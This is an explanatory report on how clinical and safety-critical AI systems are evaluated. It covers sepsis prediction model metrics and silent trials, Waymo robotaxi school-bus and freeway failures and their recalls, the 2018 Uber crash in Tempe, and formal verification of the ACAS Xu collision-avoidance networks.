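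The usual patient-level method gives each hospitalisation one score. For patients who developed sepsis, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This method gave an AUROC of 0.86.

This method overstates the model's performance because the evaluator chooses which scores to count using the date of the sepsis, which nobody knew when the model produced the scores. The calculation leaves out a false alarm two days before the sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the model had less time to give them a high score by mistake.

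The second method evaluates individual predictions in the order staff would see them. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, the researchers took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and recorded whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay. The average, which gave more weight to hours with more patients, was 0.62.

Suppose a patient's score rises to 40 at hour 9, drops to 10, rises to 30 at hour 15, and sepsis begins at hour 20. With an alert threshold of 25, the patient-level method counts one success with five hours' warning. At the prediction level, three of the hourly checks would look like this:

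| Hour | Highest recent score | Sepsis within eight hours? | Result | If repeat alerts are muted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40 | No | False alert | Staff see the alert |
| 13 | 10 | Yes | Miss | No alert |
| 15 | 30 | Yes | Correct alert | Staff see nothing |

The last column reflects many hospitals' practice of muting repeat alerts about the same patient for several hours so that staff do not start ignoring them. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the average AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They think early false alerts silenced later, better-timed ones, as at hour 15 in the example.

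The 0.53 measures the model together with the muting rule, so it understates how much information the model's scores contain. A muted alert is also not always a loss, since the first alert may have led a nurse to watch the patient more closely. The 0.62 also depends on choices such as the eight-hour window. An alert nine hours before sepsis counts as false, although a doctor might find it useful. Tuttle and colleagues accept that neither method is right for every purpose, but only the second gives a realistic idea of how often an individual alert is correct. At the prediction level, 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

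### Why the studies cannot be compared directly

Another study, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), found much better prediction-level performance. The researchers ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, also in the Boston area, again without showing the scores to staff.

| Study of version 2 | Fitted to local patients? | Alerts shown to staff? | Patient-level AUROC | Prediction-level AUROC (time window) |
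|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 (12 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | No | 0.89 | 0.84 (8 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (8 hours) |

Local fitting may explain part of the difference between 0.84 and 0.62, and the method of averaging may explain more. The Tufts team compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. Pooling all the hours also credits a model for giving higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins. At Tufts, 72% of cases began in the first 12 hours.

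The measured accuracy of a sepsis model also depends on how sepsis is defined, because no single test can diagnose it. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same patients and the same scores. Under these definitions, 2.9%, 1.2% and 2.0% of encounters involved sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.89, 0.94 and 0.85, respectively. Changing the definition alone can therefore move the AUROC by 0.09, nearly the whole gap between the best and worst sites in Wong's study. The 2021 Michigan study used yet another definition, so the difference between its AUROC of 0.63 and a version 2 result is not a valid measure of improvement. Wong's study compares the two versions fairly because both scored the same patients.

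The mix of patients also affects the result. In Dutta's study, 68% of encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home. Only 0.3% of them had sepsis, and it is easy to rank them below seriously ill patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Pooling two hospitals with very different rates of disease similarly raised the score of Zech's pneumonia detector.

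### What the Tufts results mean for 1,000 hospitalisations

At the threshold of 25 that Epic recommended for initial testing, the Tufts patient-level sensitivity was 62% and specificity was 87.6%. With a sepsis rate of 3.3%, 1,000 hospitalisations would include 33 sepsis cases and 967 others. The model would catch about 20 of the 33 and miss about 13. It would wrongly flag 12.4% of the 967, about 120.

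| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| No alert | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

One alert in seven would be correct. The 120 are patients with at least one false alert, so staff could see more than 120 false alerts on their screens.

The model correctly classifies 20 + 847 = 867 patients, an accuracy of 86.7%. A rule that never alerts would miss every case of sepsis but be 96.7% accurate, because it would be right about all 967 patients without sepsis. A hospital that compared the two by accuracy would choose the useless rule. The model's negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have sepsis, is high at 98.5%, but the rule that never alerts would also score 96.7%.

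Most of these false alerts arise because sepsis is rare. At Oregon's sepsis rate of 7.1%, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would be correct in 28% of its alerts instead of 14%.

### Why one clinician would not notice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects diagnosis, points out that clinicians see alerts for one patient at a time and so cannot judge how a model performs across a population. Suppose a doctor treats 180 patients over a few months, six of whom develop sepsis. A model with a sensitivity of 62% would catch about four of them, and one with a sensitivity of 80% would catch about five. Chance easily hides that difference, because the weaker model has a 27% probability of catching at least five of the six.

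A doctor who diagnoses sepsis in a patient without an alert has no reason to look up the patient's score from that morning. Doctors may also accept many false alerts because they know that sepsis is dangerous and hard to spot.

Late alerts can even make the model seem reliable, because an alert that appears just after a doctor orders antibiotics seems to match an expert's judgment. In Houston, half the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. To find the failure, somebody has to match the stored scores for thousands of patients with their later diagnoses and check the times.

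### How treatment changes the measurements

Once staff treat patients in response to alerts, the records no longer show what would have happened without the alerts. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) call these treatments confounding medical interventions because they change the outcomes that evaluators later use to judge the model.

The distortion can go in either direction. Under the definition Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organ function worsened. Suppose that 12 of the 120 falsely flagged patients had organ trouble from some other cause, and that the alert led doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for them. The records would show 45 sepsis cases, of which the model caught 32. Its sensitivity would appear to rise from 62% to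 71%, and its positive predictive value from 14% to 23%, although the model had not changed.

Suppose instead that early treatment prevented organ damage in 5 of the 20 patients the model caught. Those five would never meet the definition of sepsis, so their alerts would count as false. Measured sensitivity would fall to 54% (15 of 28 cases) because the model had helped prevent the other five.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) concludes from a mathematical analysis that a model can have a high AUROC after deployment without helping patients, or a low one without harming them. The paper suggests that results such as Michigan's 0.63 might therefore need to be interpreted differently. This is unlikely to explain version 1's low score. As Kamran and colleagues note, the 2021 study left out hospitalisations in which the model could have alerted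 staff, so successful alerts cannot have lowered the score much.

The problem is more serious for Wong's study, because version 2 was sending live alerts at all four sites. The team acknowledges that this may have inflated version 2's accuracy, but notes that recorded sepsis rates did not change when it arrived and that staff were already used to alerts from version 1. Both points help, but the overall rate would also have stayed the same if extra diagnoses and prevented cases cancelled out, and version 1's alerts may already have affected the earlier rates. The comparison between the versions may also favour version 2 a little, since version 1 ran silently during the comparison and could not prompt any treatment. Version 2's lead is probably too consistent across the sites for this to explain all of it.

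Some sepsis cases are missing from the evaluation whether or not the alerts are live. If nobody orders a culture or antibiotics for a patient with sepsis, the patient does not meet the evaluation's definition of sepsis and cannot count as a miss. These are the patients an early warning would help most.

### Local validation and silent trials

Local validation means testing the model on the hospital's own patients before relying on it. The best argument for it is that thresholds ranged from 14 to 37. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1's performance also varied across nine hospitals. Wong and colleagues say hospitals often install such tools without local validation.

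A hospital can test a model on its own patients and still be misled if the method is poor. If Tufts had calculated only the patient-level AUROC, it would have found 0.86 and might have gone ahead with confidence. A useful test would also report prediction-level results, separate scores produced before the first treatment order from those produced after it, and give figures for each type of patient. It would also need enough cases, because a small hospital with 33 sepsis patients could measure a sensitivity of 62% only to within about 17 percentage points either way.

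The result also goes out of date. Van Calster and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that patients, treatments and ways of recording data keep changing, so every model has an expiry date, usually unstated. Dutta and colleagues found no decline over less than six months, which is too short to show much about later years.

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on current patients and stores the scores without showing them to staff. The model's alerts therefore cannot change anyone's treatment, which removes the main distortion in Wong's study. In Dutta's silent trial, at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model detected 82% of cases with a median warning of 3.4 hours. However, it flagged about one encounter in five, and only 11% of those flags were correct. No threshold gave a positive predictive value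 above 50%.

The trial also tested whether version 2 depended on doctors' suspicions. Excluding scores recorded after the first culture or antibiotic order made little or no difference to the AUROC. Excluding scores recorded after the first lactate test reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 under the sepsis definition used in training. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not fall significantly. This seems too generous for the lactate result, although another performance measure improved in the same test.

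The four health systems in Wong's study could not run both versions in a silent trial because they relied on the alerts for patient care. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of how hospitals put AI tools into use, cites work that found no formal guidance for silent trials and wide variation in how researchers run and report them.

A silent trial cannot show whether alerts help patients, because nobody sees the alerts. To find out, a hospital can show alerts for a random half of its patients and compare survival and length of stay between the two groups. This comparison also avoids the distorted sepsis labels, because it does not depend on who was diagnosed with sepsis.

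Physicians at MetroHealth did a randomised study of this kind in the emergency department before Epic released version 2. MetroHealth reports that when staff could see the warnings, patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital on average. So a model with a mediocre AUROC may still help if staff respond well to its alerts. Other evidence on version 1 is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found patients did not get antibiotics sooner, and Dutta and colleagues cite one in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts. The second study compared patients before and after the change and used billing codes to identify sepsis, so the odds may have fallen only because the hospital started recording milder cases.

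## Failures of automated driving found on public roads

Failures on the road are easier to notice than sepsis cases that a model misses. When a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus, the bus driver sees it, and a camera on the bus may record it. Investigators have traced several such failures to a particular step in the software, but fixing them has been harder. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, has twice had the same kind of failure recur after updating its cars.

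### From sensing to braking

An automated car repeats five steps many times a second.

1. Sensing. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, record the surroundings.
2. Classification. Software groups the measurements into objects, labels each one (pedestrian, bicycle, vehicle) and tracks it from moment to moment.
3. Prediction. The software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds.
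4. Planning. It picks a path and speed that avoid those predicted positions and obey traffic rules.
5. Control. It turns the plan into steering and braking.

Learned models usually classify objects and predict their paths, while planning often combines learned models with written rules. Each step uses the output of the previous one. In many designs the planner receives an object's label, position and predicted path, but not the camera image, so it cannot correct a wrong label. The label also affects the predicted path, because a parked car will probably stay where it is and a pedestrian at a crosswalk will probably cross.

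A failure can also start after the software detects a hazard, when it plans the wrong response. In May 2026 Waymo recalled cars that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. The company described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

### The 2018 death in Tempe

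On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash and published its findings in 2019.

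| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None yet |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Staying still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
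| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's lane |

The radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away, but the software kept changing its classification of her. The prediction step made this much worse. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated her as an object with no history of movement even though she was walking steadily across the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

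The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before any emergency response so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. The delay reduced false alarms at the risk of more misses, a trade-off hospitals also face when they set alert thresholds. It used up most of the remaining time, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A rough calculation shows that the early errors used up the distance the car needed to stop. At 45 mph a car travels about 20 metres a second and needs about 29 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. The car was about 50 metres away when the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, so it could still have stopped, but it was less than 4 metres away when the delay ended.

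Two backups might have prevented the death, but Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was driving, and the operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. The crash involved an experimental car in 2018, so it is weak evidence of how often current robotaxis fail, but it is still one of the most detailed public records of an error going uncaught at every step.

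### Waymo and stopped school buses

US traffic law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. A Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, introduced a fault in how the cars handled this situation. On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta with nobody at the wheel stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side while children were getting off.

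NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. In its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the regulator noted that the cars were covering about two million miles a week and thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. By late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19. In one of them, according to a letter from the district's lawyer quoted in WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, and the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it would (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

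Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features to keep the car from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. They caused no trouble at school buses until the August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and it moved the car. Because the new prediction method triggered an old planning rule, the car could break the law even when its sensing and classification were correct. The filing does not identify which of these parts Waymo trained and which it wrote by hand.

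Waymo installed a software update between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The recall was a legal notice of a defect, and the cars did not go back to a garage.

Evidence soon appeared that the problem had continued, though some of it was weak. *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, in Transport Topics, reports that five of the Austin violations came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about its updates. But Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of those cars may have had the old software. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials also pointed to at least three incidents after the 17th.

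On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to check whether a remedy had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

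These later incidents show that Waymo's cars went on passing school buses after the update, but the update may still have made such incidents less frequent. The fault was widespread for only about nine weeks before the update, and roughly four times as many school weeks passed between the update and the query. At a constant weekly rate, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the update, so the rate could have fallen even though most of them did. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, whose writers read the filing, reports that NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the change. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March, which suggests improvement, although a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it.

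### The remote worker's answer

At least one later incident involved a human mistake. The NTSB described it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, an empty Waymo car was driving on an undivided street in Austin. A school bus facing the other way had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

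The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to the company's remote assistance service, and a worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved off, and there was no crash.

The car moved after the worker gave it a wrong answer. In the recall, by contrast, the software moved the car off because it had calculated that the car was in the way. But the software and its designers also contributed to the January incident. The system needed help to recognise large flashing signals in good light, and it allowed a single reply to restart the car while the signals were still active. A more cautious design might have kept the car still until the stop arms folded, or sent the question to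 a second worker.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its preliminary account does not cover what the software had detected on its own, what images the worker saw, or how much time and training the worker had. If the images were poor or late, the equipment would be partly responsible for the worker's "No". The NTSB is also investigating the other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January with a bus on a special-needs route, and plans to issue safety recommendations.

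### Closed freeway lanes and police directions

Waymo's second recurring failure was driving into closed sections of freeways. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers a recall of 3,871 vehicles, Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The first would be a classification error and the second a planning error.

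Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software to address both causes, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company changed the software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

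The next day a Waymo car tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across a freeway to hold traffic back. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before officers blocked it. No sign or lane marking indicates that drivers should stay back, but Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that a driver who has never seen this manoeuvre will usually still slow down and stay behind the police.

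California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". A few days later, Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One addresses the 11 times its cars entered closed lanes, none of which caused a collision or injury. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways.

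The other recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. Waymo issued it after a collision in which one of its cars had been obeying an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November. The car may have failed to retain the officer's last signal, much as Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, but the published accounts do not give the technical cause.

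### How people found these failures

The failures came to light in different ways, and only some of them through Waymo's own monitoring.

| Failure | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| School bus in Atlanta | A media report prompted NHTSA's investigation |
| School buses in Austin | The school district documented the incidents |
| First known case of the recalled school-bus fault | Waymo's field monitoring |
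| Car at the rolling roadblock | Police officers at the scene |
| Police hand signals | A collision |
| Child struck near a school in Santa Monica, January 2026 | A crash report to NHTSA |

Waymo's monitoring found the school-bus fault. The first case it identified happened on 22 September 2025, the date of the Atlanta incident, and in October its engineers noticed that such events were increasing and found the cause. But when NHTSA opened its investigation that month, the agency's file listed one incident, taken from the media report, and none reported by the manufacturer. Cameras on Austin's buses may also have made the problem look more local than it was. The bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph passing vehicles, and a district without them would have less evidence to send to a regulator.

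NHTSA learned through mandatory crash reports that a Waymo automated vehicle had struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. It recorded one injury in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). NHTSA and the NTSB are still investigating. The collision alone does not prove a software fault, since a child can step out too close to a vehicle for any driver to stop.

### Comparisons with human drivers

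Waymo maintains that its cars are much safer than human drivers. When it announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. In September 2026 the company claimed 95% fewer serious crashes.

The main published evidence comes from Waymo's own researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crashes per mile over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries. A 92% reduction is the same as Peña's 12 times fewer. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of crash reports, and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries over 25.3 million miles.

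The human crash rate in this comparison is an estimate, because drivers don't report every minor crash to the police and researchers have to adjust for the missing ones. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would have a lower rate. But the differences are large, and the insurance claims don't depend on police reports. Waymo's cars probably cause fewer injuries per mile than the average human driver on the city streets where they have driven most.

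Kusano's team compared driving on surface streets, so the results do not show how safe the cars are in freeway construction zones. The study also combined miles from many software releases, so it does not show how safe any single release was, including the one that introduced the school-bus fault. The estimate for serious crashes is less precise than the one for all injuries because serious crashes are rare, and deaths are even rarer.

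Crash rates also leave out failures that do not injure anyone. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the recalled school-bus fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in that time, or roughly 1.2 million miles per citation. None of those incidents involved a collision, so they did not affect the crash rate. A fleet could repeatedly pass school buses illegally and still have a low crash rate.

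The number of miles is also the wrong denominator, since most miles do not involve a school bus. If Waymo's cars met 600 stopped school buses in those seven weeks, twelve violations would mean a failure at one bus in 50. If they met 60,000, it would be one in 5,000. Waymo's recall filing does not give the number of encounters, so nobody can calculate the rate from it. The company said its updated cars do better than human drivers at school buses, and its safety board reviewed how often people pass them illegally, but the filing does not include those figures either. The five other vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January show that human drivers are a low standard for this task.

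If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the driver behind may read it correctly. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a layout that one car mishandles can cause the next to make the same mistake, as happened when seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day. The shared software also lets Waymo correct every car within two weeks once it has a working fix. Until then, road workers and schoolchildren in the situations the software handles badly are at greatest risk, even if everyone else on the road is safer.

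## What can be proved about a learned collision-avoidance system

Robotaxi companies found many of their cars' faults only after the cars were on public roads, but aviation authorities expect evidence of safety before a system carries passengers. For one family of small neural networks designed to keep drones from hitting other aircraft, researchers can prove that a network obeys a stated rule for every input in a given range. Such a proof covers the network's advice only at a single moment, so it does not show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision.

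### Learned models in today's aircraft

The learned models that have flown so far are mostly prototypes or advisers, such as the PilotEye camera system. According to AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (2026), Dassault has flight-tested two AI algorithms in the cockpit of its Rafale fighter but is aiming for a version of the aircraft due in the 2030s. Collins Aerospace developed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that Collins chose this function as a low-risk trial because the pilot can ignore the recommendation. The US Federal Aviation Administration agreed with Collins on what evidence would show that the network met the agency's rules.

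Collins needed a special agreement because the usual method of certifying aircraft software does not fit a neural network. Engineers normally write down each requirement, such as "warn the crew below 500 feet", and link it to the lines of code that carry it out. They also link every line back to a requirement, which exposes code that serves no requirement. They cannot make these links in a network because no single parameter carries out a requirement.

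Engineers also check that their tests run every part of the code, including branches for rare situations. This check is almost meaningless for a network, because every unit takes part in the calculation for every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

European regulators will not at first accept learned components at their two most critical safety levels. An industry standard for certifying them is late. In August 2025 SAE International (2025), which is writing the standard with EUROCAE, expected to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December.

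### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises whether to turn away from another aircraft, called the intruder. Its developers first built it as a lookup table, which stores the best action for each point on a grid of possible situations. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern that certified aircraft computers would not have enough memory for it. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to replace the table, which reduced the memory to less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adds that a network can sometimes outperform the table, because it gives a continuous range of answers instead of jumping from one grid point to the next.

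The system uses seven pieces of information:

1. the distance to the intruder
2. the direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading
3. the intruder's heading, relative to the drone's
4. the drone's speed
5. the intruder's speed
6. the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
7. the previous advice

The researchers allowed nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five items as inputs and scores five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

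Earlier collision-avoidance work included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so any number of simulations leaves gaps in which a network could give bad advice.

### Proving a statement about every input

Formal verification means proving a statement of this form:

for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y

Here f is the network, x is a set of inputs, X is a region of possible inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. X might contain every situation in which the intruder is directly ahead within certain distances and speeds. Y might contain every set of scores in which "clear of conflict" does not win. A proof covers every x in X, which testing cannot do because X contains infinitely many and each test checks only one.

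A program called a solver searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output is outside Y. The statement is false if the solver finds one, which engineers can then study, and true if the solver shows that none exists. The solver may also run out of time before doing either.

The search is hard because of the network's 300 on-off units, called ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive (on) or zero if it is not (off). Once a solver fixes which units are on, the network becomes a linear formula that standard methods can check quickly. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer checking a billion patterns a second would need more than 10⁷³ years to check them all.

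Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, mostly avoids listing the patterns. A tiny network adapted from their paper shows how. It has one input x between 0 and 1 and two units, A = max(0, x) and B = max(0, −x), and its output is A + B. Suppose an engineer claims that the output is always below 0.5.

1. The solver sets every value to 0. A counterexample needs an output of at least 0.5, so the solver raises the output to 0.5.
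2. The output must equal A + B, so the solver raises A to 0.5.
3. A can be 0.5 only if x is 0.5, so the solver changes x to 0.5.
4. B now receives −0.5 and passes on 0, so all the values are consistent. The input x = 0.5 is a counterexample, and the claim is false.

The solver never had to split the problem into one case with A or B on and another with it off. Reluplex does this if repairs to the same unit keep failing. It also calculates the range of values each unit can take. In the tiny network, x is never negative, so B is always off and the solver can ignore it. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

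Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. A solver that handles ACAS Xu well may be too slow to use on another network of the same size.

### What held and what failed

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one.

| Property | Networks where it held | Failed | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
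| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. The network never advises "clear of conflict" in one set of situations with the intruder directly ahead | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. The same rule for a second set of such situations | 42 | 0 | 0 |
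| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. With large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6, 9 and 10. Other checks for consistent advice | 3 | 0 | 0 |

For property 8, the solver found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Proving property 1 took about four and a half days of computing, and proving property 6 took two days for a single network.

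Solvers are now much faster. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives times for single ACAS Xu problems that mostly range from about a second to about a minute. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three solvers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The 186 problems include the five on which Reluplex ran out of time. They also cover networks that the 2017 study did not check for properties 2 to 4, so the totals do not match the table.

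The best solvers now calculate upper and lower limits on the values in every layer. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the solver splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. Solvers use graphics processors to calculate many of these limits at once, so part of the gain since 2017 comes from better hardware.

Solvers have bugs too. The competition's organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the solver that came fourth, and one from the winner. They count a claimed proof as wrong only if another solver finds a valid counterexample, so a false proof would go undetected if every solver missed the counterexample. One set of problems contains deliberately hidden counterexamples to test for this, and the winner's one penalty was for a problem in that set. For ACAS Xu, three separate solvers agreed, which makes a wrong answer unlikely. In the longer term,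 the organisers want solvers to produce proofs that another program can check.

### What a proof leaves out

A solver checks the requirement it is given, even if the requirement is wrong. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later judged the networks' behaviour acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so a drone that is already turning may get advice to keep turning even though the intruder is now far away. Leaving out a necessary requirement is more dangerous, because a network can then pass every check and still behave badly in the situations the requirement would have covered.

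A proof also takes the inputs as given. If a sensor places an intruder 3 kilometres away when it is 2 kilometres away, the network may give advice that is right for 3 kilometres but wrong for 2. Engineers can allow for small errors by proving that the advice stays the same when the inputs change slightly. Katz and colleagues tried this for five situations on one network. In three, the advice stayed the same when every input could change by up to 0.1 on the scale they used. In the other two, it stayed the same for changes up to 0.025 but not 0.05. They could prove this kind of stability for all situations at once only on small networks.

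Rounding is a smaller gap, but it affects both the solver and the aircraft. Most proofs treat numbers as exact, while computers round them after nearly every step. If two advisories have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one the system selects. Reluplex also rounded its own calculations, so its developers acknowledged that they could not guarantee its results. An aircraft's computer may also round differently from the one used to train or verify the network. Some researchers therefore want to verify the program that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of C code, from single units to whole networks, for testing tools that do this.

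The largest gap arises because the network gives advice repeatedly while both aircraft move. Suppose a drone and an intruder fly straight at each other at 100 metres per second each. The network advises "strong left" for five seconds, which turns the drone 15 degrees, then "strong right" for five seconds, which turns it back. After ten seconds, the aircraft are about 2 kilometres closer, and the drone is on its original heading, only about 130 metres to one side of its original path. The network never advised "clear of conflict" with the intruder ahead, so it satisfied properties 3 and 4 throughout.

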